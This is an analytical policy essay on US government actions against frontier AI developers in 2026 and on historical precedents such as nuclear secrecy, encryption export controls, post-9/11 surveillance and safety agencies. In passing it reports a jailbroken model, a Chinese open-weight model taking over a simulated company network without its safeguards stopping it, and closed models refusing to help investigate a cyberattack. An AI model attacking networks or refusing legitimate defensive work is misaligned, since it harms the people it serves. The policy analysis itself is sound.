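According to Fortune, Lutnick also said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only that the jailbreak no longer worried him. But "American interests" is a much looser standard than resistance to jailbreaks, and a future secretary could apply it to almost anything a model does.

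A lawsuit can do little for a company in this position, because even a quick ruling may come too late. Lin moved quickly in the Pentagon case, yet her first injunction came 27 days after the directives. At that pace, a judge would have blocked the Fable order nine days after Lutnick withdrew it. Negotiating was the faster way back to market, but in the negotiations Anthropic made commitments about models it had not yet built. Even without an AI regulator, Lutnick got the sort of bargaining power Patel expects one to have.

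### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI did so. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing on 1 July, describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic.

A request is gentler than an export order but harder to challenge, because officials don't have to identify a legal power or make a finding, and if the company agrees, a court may have nothing to review. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model after, according to one official, that competitor refused to pause.

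The administration decided not to publish the framework due on 1 August, which could have made such requests more predictable. Developers might have learned from it which abilities officials would test for and how long a review could last.

The government has good reasons to keep parts of a framework like this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. Neither reason applies to deadlines or the rules for appeals. If those are secret, developers, Congress and the public can't tell whether officials are treating developers alike.

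### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

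The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The agency had a safety reason for asking, since banks and hospitals need time to replace weak encryption before criminals learn to break it. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications and would benefit from weaknesses that others did not know about, so a pause could serve both purposes. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can count on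 such discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories.

### What the two sides make of these events

Critics of regulation see the year as proof that officials will abuse safety powers. They argue that officials who stretched laws about saboteurs and foreign spies this far would do worse with a law that let them decide which models are safe. Supporters of regulation blame what happened on the lack of such a law. Transformer calls the Fable shutdown the "worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. Anthropic, the company affected, still says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

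| Action | What officials had to show | Could the company object first? | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designations | A risk of sabotage, subversion or manipulation | No | Two courts |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | No law authorised it | No | Struck down in California |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | No | A customer's lawsuit |
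| GPT-5.6 request | Nothing | It could decline | None |
| Cryptography request | Nothing | They could decline, and announced no pause | None |

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Officials acted in haste and in secret, and they targeted the same company twice in four months. A critic can see this as bad faith, while a supporter can say that any government facing a frightening new model without a proper procedure would improvise. Lutnick's right to reimpose controls also fits both accounts, since he would want it whether he feared another jailbreak or liked having a hold over Anthropic.

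The supporters' explanation works better for the Fable case than for the Pentagon case. Section 3252 already contained a fairly narrow definition. Congress also required the secretary to explain to its committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth only asserted that there were none. He ignored these criteria, and a judge took a month to restrain him and six months to reach a final ruling. He won under the 2018 Act because two judges thought "otherwise manipulate" was broad enough to cover an honest company's safety training. Written criteria therefore help only if the wording is tight and someone can enforce them quickly. The first condition is close to Patel's own complaint about vague terms.

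The critics' explanation does not easily account for GPT-5.6, which officials asked OpenAI to hold back even though the company had announced a deal to supply the Pentagon in the same week that Anthropic lost its place there. The terms on which Fable returned also suggest that the shutdown was not merely revenge. Since the autumn, the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the reported conditions all concern security and none required this.

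So the designation looks mainly like political punishment, at least in its wider forms, while the Fable order looks more like a real security worry that officials handled badly. The judgement about the Fable order is much less certain because there is very little evidence to go on, whereas the Pentagon case produced a court record.

A dated technical assessment would be the most useful missing evidence. In the Pentagon case the dates were damning, because Hegseth announced his decision on 27 February and Michael wrote down the reasons on 2 March. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had concluded before 12 June that the jailbroken Fable was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, the safety explanation would be much stronger. If the center had tested nothing, or had found the two models equally dangerous while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, it would be hard not to conclude that officials had singled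 Anthropic out.

A full list of the government's requests to developers would also help. Anthropic and OpenAI are only two companies, and the list should show whether officials have asked the same of a developer whose owner is close to the president when its model had similar abilities and flaws.

A new law would test the two sides' predictions more directly. If supporters are right, officials will mostly keep to clear criteria and lose in court when they don't. If critics are right, officials will stretch the criteria or go back to private requests. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have been such a test. It would have let the commerce secretary, who ordered the Fable shutdown, issue provisional orders that could last more than twice as long as the shutdown did, but he would have had to justify them.

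## Nuclear secrecy and encryption controls as precedents

Congress has not yet passed a law for frontier models, so both sides look to technologies that the United States has tried to control before. In 1946 the government took control of nearly everything to do with atomic energy. It also regulated strong encryption as a weapon for decades, until it lifted most of the restrictions in 1999. Supporters of AI controls tend to cite atomic energy, while advocates of open models tend to cite encryption.

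### Atomic energy under the 1946 Act

Physicists began keeping fission research secret before any official asked them to. From early 1939 Leo Szilard, a refugee scientist at Columbia University, urged colleagues to hold back their results because he feared Nazi Germany would use them. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules, describes one case in which withholding results probably worked. In 1940 American scientists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it.

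After the war, legislators considered leaving basic science free and restricting only technical know-how, but they could not find a clear line between the two. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave control of both to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country and, apart from small research facilities, every plant that could make them. Companies needed a licence to use atomic energy commercially. Before licensing any kind of commercial use, the commission had to report to Congress on it and wait 90 days. It also had to refuse or restrict licences that would foster a monopoly.

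The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel to generate power. Anyone who disclosed such data to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. The current version of this provision, *Communication of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, still allows life imprisonment. The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who needed access to the data.

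Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, but restricted data is "born classified". It is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. In theory, a physicist could write down a new idea and have no right to keep her own notes.

Officials mostly enforced this through requests. In March 1950 the commission asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four agreed. According to the history, there was only one lawsuit against a private party who refused. Most of the Act's effect on liberty therefore doesn't appear in court cases, and the same is true of the government's private requests to AI developers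 in 2026.

Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that industry could build nuclear power stations. The commission could now release information unless it posed an "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had allowed publication only if it did no harm to national security. Under rules from 1998, the energy secretary or deputy secretary must decide personally, in writing, before the government treats privately produced information as restricted.

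### The Progressive case

The only lawsuit came in 1979, when The Progressive, a political magazine, planned an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that public facts can become restricted data when someone puts them together.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build the bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build one sooner.

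The judge then compared two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but people can repeal bad laws and overthrow dictators. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". Supporters of AI rules reason similarly when they argue for preventing irreversible catastrophes.

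Warren never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of a nuclear war. By his own account, the article could only speed up a country that already had most of what it needed. A small chance of annihilation can outweigh a certain loss of liberty, but a judge who doesn't ask how small the chance is will side with the government whenever it names a large enough disaster.

The injunction didn't keep the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it. After another newspaper printed a second letter revealing the secret, the government abandoned the case, and Morland's article appeared in November. In the meantime, Warren had written an opinion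 that the defendants were not allowed to read. The Progressive told its readers that the cost of such a case "could easily destroy" a magazine like itself.

### The Baruch Plan

American officials also tried to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946, a government committee proposed a world authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make atomic weapons. The committee left out any punishment for cheating because it did not want to suggest that it distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

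The Americans would not give up their bombs until adequate controls existed, while Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted to ban the weapons first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, also refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even if it had been better drafted. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and the Americans never considered concessions on the main terms. An international AI project could fail for the same reason. If America proposed one while it was ahead, China would have to stop trying to catch up before it knew whether America would keep its commitments.

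### What nuclear controls achieved

Nuclear secrecy failed against the most important rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project at Los Alamos, began spying for the Soviets as early as 1942. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, his information was a key factor in Soviet progress. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

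Control of nuclear materials has a better record than secrecy about weapon designs. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no private group has built one, although the basic designs have been public for decades. Treaties, alliances and military threats contributed to this, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was not the only cause. But even a country that knows how to build a bomb has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which is difficult, expensive and hard to hide.

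Opponents of AI regulation point out that the governments that restricted civilian use of nuclear technology went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, so the controls left the most dangerous use with the people who had the strongest motive to pursue it. This is a fair warning about AI laws that bind companies but exempt the armed forces. These opponents also blame regulation for the stagnation of nuclear power. The eight-year state monopoly under the 1946 Act certainly held industry back, but accidents and high construction costs also contributed to its later troubles.

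### How scholars draw opposite lessons

Scholars disagree about what this history means for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear analogy to make recommendations about AI, and these works conflict on several important points.

Grace finds that Szilard's secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success, though it made physicists more aware of how others might use their research. Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would learn their main ideas and leave them little time. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy itself can do harm by damaging an organisation's own deliberations and trust between countries. Szilard came to a similar view. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* records him telling the Senate in 1945 that keeping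 scientists from sharing information had delayed the American bomb.

Boudreaux and colleagues take the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead, while Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the plan's idea of international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is one of the most popular models for an AI agency, but most studies stress its limits. Its inspectors track physical material, whereas software spreads easily and changes fast. Baker replies that governments could verify an AI treaty if they focused on chips.

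*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares safeguards against loss of control of AI with the control rods and emergency cooling that prevent a reactor from melting down. It also adapts nuclear deterrence, suggesting that the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure could deter a country from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. The reactor comparison is weaker than it sounds, because engineers can calculate what a control rod will do, while the paper itself describes AI systems as "grown" rather than designed, and current methods of controlling them as only moderately dependable.

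Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because people can take concepts from it, learn what failed and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This conclusion is reasonable but modest. Serious people proposed a world atomic authority in 1946, but that doesn't make a world AI authority any more likely to work. Hatz excluded articles that discussed the analogy but didn't examine nuclear history in enough detail, so her sample may lean towards people who already found the comparison worthwhile.

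### Encryption as a munition

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* cites an account of how the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to extend the inherent secrecy of atomic energy information to cryptography through voluntary agreement instead of legislation. The NSA's 2026 request to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same approach.

For most of the twentieth century, governments had the best encryption methods almost to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a system in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only her private key can decrypt it, so two strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret.

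The American government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption through export law, classing it as a munition until 1996, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) recount in *Doomed to Repeat History?*. Companies could sell strong products at home but needed permission to sell them abroad, and the government limited the length of the keys in exported products. A common limit in the early 1990s was 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys, few enough for computers of the time to search. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

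Many companies responded by exporting weaker products or staying out of foreign markets, and experts predicted billions of dollars in losses. Foreigners could already get strong encryption made elsewhere. In 2015, after the law had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, which let attackers break into connections that users thought were secure.

### The Clipper chip

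In 1993 the White House proposed a chip for telephones, called Clipper, that would give the public strong encryption and still let the authorities listen. It used key escrow, which worked like this:

1. The manufacturer built a unique key into each chip, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy.
2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
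3. The chip also sent a block of data containing the temporary key, locked with the chip's own key.
4. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, unlock the block and decrypt the call.

Companies, privacy groups and politicians from across the spectrum objected. Then, in 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that a user could make an encrypted call that the police would be unable to decrypt. The receiving chip checked the block of data with only a 16-bit code, so someone could generate fake blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Kehl and colleagues call this discovery the final blow to Clipper.

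Officials then proposed software in which a certified third party would hold the keys. They offered to let companies export stronger encryption if the companies agreed to keep keys, so a company had to help with surveillance to get permission to export it. This is the kind of bargaining Patel expects from an AI regulator.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow ended mainly because industry convinced the government that the policy would limit the global growth of American technology companies. If so, the defeat of key escrow offers only limited comfort to people who care about liberty, because users wanted the same thing as powerful businesses, and AI developers' interests are more divided.

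### Bernstein's case and the end of the controls

As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he needed one for both the program and his academic paper on the method. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges ruled that the encryption export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The rules also let people export printed code but restricted the same code on a floppy disk. The judges did not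 need proof that anyone had abused these powers, because the threat of refusal is enough to make people censor themselves.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before those judges reached a decision. The ruling also concerned source code, and courts are less likely to protect a model's weights because nobody can read ideas in them.

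In September 1999 the White House said it would remove nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Strong encryption now protects online banking, medical records and private messages. Kehl and colleagues, who work for an organisation that campaigns for privacy, treat the result as a clear success. But police see a drawback. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, complained that default encryption on phones would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law".

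### Why advocates of open models cite encryption

Advocates of open models expect AI controls to fail as the encryption controls did. *America Should Out-Open China*, an essay from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, argues that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen a telephone that the American government could listen to, so only law-abiding people would have had the weaker product. Coin Center thinks closed AI models repeat this mistake, since some refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its servers. It adds that restrictions on American models will push foreign customers towards Chinese ones.

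This argument is strong for models that people can already download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. An American law can't recall those weights, just as export rules in the 1990s couldn't recall encryption software that was already abroad.

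But Clipper is an awkward comparison, because it would have given the government a way into private conversations, whereas a model that refuses a request doesn't let anyone listen in. The weakened export software is a closer match, because companies that sold it also gave honest customers a worse product to keep a better one from enemies.

Encryption was also less dangerous to release. A criminal who encrypts his messages is harder to catch, but the software doesn't help him make a pathogen. Coin Center accepts that open technologies will help some criminals, and argues that concentrated power is more dangerous than a few criminal syndicates. Accepting that risk is reasonable with encryption, but much riskier with AI that might let a syndicate do damage that once only a state could do.

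### Comparing the technologies feature by feature

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it? | The design, but not the material | Yes, almost for free | The weights, but not the computers |
| Does it need scarce physical inputs? | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Yes for training and large-scale use, but much less for running one copy |
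| Do civilian and military uses separate? | Partly: bombs are military, but civilian plants can help make them | No | Mostly not |
| Do defenders need it too? | For deterrence | Yes, it is itself a defence | Yes against cyberattacks, much less against pathogens |

Theft does more damage with AI than it did with the bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union bomb designs, but it still had to build plants to make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. A stolen training method is more like a stolen bomb design, because the thief still needs chips to use it.

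Running one copy of a large model takes fairly little hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would fit on about 20 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could rent that many. But if those 20 chips can run 100 agents at once, running a million agents would take 200,000 chips and something like 200 megawatts of electricity. A government would have a much better chance of finding a data centre that size than the criminals' 20 chips.

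Training a frontier model also takes enormous computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. The encryption controls had no comparable target, since anyone with an ordinary computer could write and run the software.

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategy, brought up the cost of frontier AI in an exchange with Coin Center. Coin Center replied that the internet also needed vast investment in cables and data centres, yet its main protocols stayed open. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will pay for open models, but it doesn't show that those models are as hard to control as encryption, because governments can find cables and data centres.

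Chips are harder to track than uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, favour controls on computing hardware but point out that chips give off no detectable radiation. They also note that publishing a model's weights can let people get around hardware controls, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent.

Separating civilian from military uses was already difficult with nuclear energy. In 1946 Senator Johnson said scientists had told his committee that a country producing nuclear power was 75% of the way to a weapon. Even so, an inspector can measure how much plutonium a reactor has produced and check whether any is missing. An inspector who counted every chip in a data centre would not know whether the chips were being used to search for new medicines or to plan a cyberattack. In this respect AI is closer to encryption, since a bank and an army can use the same product.

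Defenders need AI against cyberattacks, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, much as a hospital needs encryption to protect its records. Hydrogen bombs are different, because giving one to every resident of a city would not make the city safer from them. AI that could help design a pathogen is closer to the bomb in this respect, because most people have no defensive use for that ability.

Frontier AI is more like nuclear technology before release and more like encryption afterwards. During training, a government can find the chips and set conditions on their use. After a developer publishes the weights, a government can still restrict who gets enough chips to run the model on a huge scale, but it can do little about a criminal who needs only one copy. A rule meant to keep a dangerous ability from small groups therefore has to work before the weights are published.

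Controls on computing power will weaken unless governments keep updating them. A bomb of a given design needs roughly as much plutonium today as it did decades ago, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years.

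## Surveillance laws and safety agencies as precedents

The histories of nuclear secrecy and encryption help to predict whether controls on AI would work. Whether officials would use those controls only for their intended purpose is a separate question. People who expect abuse tend to think of American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while those who don't are more likely to think of the agencies that certify aircraft and approve medicines.

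### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every phone call

Before 2001, American investigators working on foreign intelligence or terrorism could get a special court order for the records of only four kinds of business, such as vehicle-rental and storage firms. They needed specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, extended these orders to "any tangible things". Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that the section also lowered the standard of proof. At first, the FBI only had to specify that it wanted the records for an investigation. Congress later tightened this standard with the word that became notorious, requiring reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant" to an investigation.

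The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government brought the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's lawyers. Phone companies had to hand over nearly all their call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

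The government argued that analysts could trace a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching a complete set of phone records, so the whole set was relevant even though almost every call in it was innocent. Before a search, one of 22 NSA officials had to find reasonable suspicion that a phone number was associated with terrorism. An analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts in turn. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers. From 2012 the NSA could run these searches automatically and store the results together, according to *Statement of David Medine* (2014).

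The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, rejected the government's reading of section 215 on four grounds in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). First, the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. Second, the government could call them relevant only by defining the word circularly. Third, companies had to supply future records as well as existing ones. Fourth, section 215 allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

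In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". It noted that it had once narrowed a demand for the contents of an accountant's three filing cabinets because the demand was too broad.

The programme is good evidence that officials will stretch a vague term, as Dwarkesh Patel argues. But the NSA began collecting the records more than four years before the government relied on section 215, so Congress could not have prevented the programme by rejecting the section. Judges were eventually able to hold the government to the law's wording.

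### Why a challenge took seven years

Phone companies could not tell their customers about the orders, so customers who had a reason to sue didn't know that they needed to. The Second Circuit observed that the companies had little reason to object, because they would not want to antagonise the government and the law protected them from liability if they complied.

The surveillance court renewed the bulk collection programme about every 90 days, 41 times by 2015. It did not write an opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the programme until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden exposed it. By then, Congress had extended section 215 without a public debate on bulk collection.

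The oversight board could not help either, because it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. Its chairman took office a week before the first news story. The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for AI would also be unable to help if its seats were left empty.

The ordinary checks worked fairly quickly once the public knew about the programme. The board reported within eight months, and the appeals court ruled within two years. Secrecy therefore accounts for about seven of the nine years that the programme ran under section 215.

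An AI company has strong reason to go to court if the government orders it to withdraw a model. But a company that complies with the government by quietly training its model to avoid criticising tariffs gives up little, much like the phone companies.

### What the phone records were worth

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified material, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis.

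The board also found no evidence of bad faith by the officials who ran the programme. The case is therefore an example of conscientious people building something far larger than the law allowed, rather than of a despot abusing a safety law. The board still thought the programme harmful, because people who know the government keeps their call records may be afraid to phone a journalist or a campaign group.

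In 2020 another appeals court held that the programme had been unlawful, but upheld the convictions of the four Somali immigrants whose case had raised the issue (Setzer (2020), in *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*). According to the ruling, *United States v. Moalin*, the judges checked the classified record and found that the government had not needed the phone records to justify its wiretap.

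### The ratchet thesis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs proposed a general account of how such powers grow. In a crisis, the public demands action and the government takes new powers. Afterwards it gives up only some of them, so its authority ratchets up to a higher level than before. Higgs cared more about what a government may do than about the size of its budget. He thought people get used to new powers, which makes the next expansion easier.

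American history gives him mixed support. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made disloyal speech a crime, in December 1920, about two years after the armistice. But the Espionage Act of 1917 is still in force. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to over 40% in 1944 and was back to about 11% by 1948. Rationing and most price controls ended too, but employers still withhold income tax from wages, as Congress required in 1943.

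Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act complicates the thesis because it is a crisis power that receded almost completely, though this took more than 18 years and a leak. It lapsed on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress revived it with new limits that ended the NSA's bulk collection. It expired again on 15 March 2020, and Congress had not renewed it when Liu wrote a year later. A letter from the Department of Justice quotes the expiry clause, which returned the law to its text of 25 October 2001, the day before the PATRIOT Act took effect. Investigations that had already begun could continue under the expired rules.

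Section 702, a separate law, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, which also captures messages from Americans. It lapsed on 12 June 2026 after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, partly over privacy and partly because Democrats objected to the acting intelligence director. Collection has continued because the surveillance court approves it a year at a time, and its last order runs until March 2027. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill.

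Secrecy is also a problem. In March the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals the law has required since 2024, but it authorised another year of collection. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September and had done neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. If an AI law has an expiry date, orders issued under it should expire too.

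The ratchet thesis describes a real tendency, but it is hard to refute because governments keep some new power after almost every crisis and the thesis does not predict how much. Leicht expects a similar pattern with AI, in which officials overreach, retreat partway after protests and keep some of the power they took. The Fable episode fits this pattern, since Lutnick withdrew the export controls but reserved the right to bring them back.

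### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, allocate scarce materials and finance new factories. It also let him requisition property, control wages and prices, intervene in labour disputes and restrict consumer credit, powers that Congress allowed to lapse in 1953.

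The remaining powers came to serve many more purposes. Congress widened the Act's definition of national defence to include energy supplies, disaster relief and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to California in 2001, obtain ventilators in 2020 and relieve a shortage of baby formula in 2022. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers to report on their largest training runs, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

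The Act therefore lost its harshest powers but gained a much wider range of uses as Congress renewed it more than 50 times. None of the later uses was repressive in itself. But Congress wasn't considering baby formula or AI when it passed the Act in 1950, so a legislator who grants a power for one emergency can't rely on the original purpose to limit its later use.

A famous abuse of the same period was President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in April 1952, for which he claimed authority from the Constitution rather than the Act. The Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. The seizure was public, and the steel companies had money and a strong reason to sue.

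### Aircraft and medicines

Safety agencies also grew out of disasters. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required drug makers to show that their products were safe. It created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. These measures are ratchets too, but few people want to undo them, and a power that outlasts its crisis is only a problem if it does more harm than good.

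To sell a new airliner, a manufacturer has to show the FAA through analysis and tests that the design meets published standards. For example, everyone must be able to leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, and a failure that would cause a crash should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA also approves the factory's production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate.

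Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimated in 2024 that one air passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Certification explains only part of this 39-fold improvement, since engines, radar and pilot training also got better and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

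Certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years, during which an AI developer might replace its best model a dozen times. Certification can also fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI laws that let a developer choose its evaluator carry a similar risk.

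Drug approval has saved lives and probably also led to some deaths. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring proof that drugs work, on top of the existing requirement that they be safe.

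The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year to 16 since the law passed, and he thought the law did more harm than good. Other economists attributed part of the fall to a shortage of new discoveries. Recent estimates of the average cost of developing a drug, including the cost of failures, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. Regulation accounts for an unknown share of that.

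The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* argues that regulators err towards caution because nobody blames them for inventions that never appear. This bias is real, but people do sometimes notice when regulators delay a product. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later sped up approvals for serious diseases.

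Politicians have interfered with drug approval too. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her in April 2013 and called her decision politically motivated. The agency's scientists had reviewed the evidence and written down their reasons, which gave him solid grounds. The correction still took 16 months, which would be far too long for a frontier model.

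A comparison within aviation suggests that these agencies' good record has little to do with the industry they regulate. The US government's no-fly list grew from fewer than 20 names on 11 September 2001 to about 81,000 by 2016, most of them foreigners. Officials compiled it in secret and for years would not tell travellers whether they were on it. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the appeals process was unconstitutional. The same government certified aircraft throughout this time without any comparable scandal. Its certifiers checked machines against published standards, whereas the officials who ran the list had to predict the behaviour of people who could not see the evidence.

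### Broadcasting, where licences reached speech

American radio stations have needed a federal licence since 1912. Stations that shared a frequency still drowned each other out, so in 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission and let it refuse licences. The legal standard for granting one is "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which sets no measurable limit. The law also forbids the regulator to censor programmes, but the regulator can still influence them indirectly because it can refuse to renew a station's licence.

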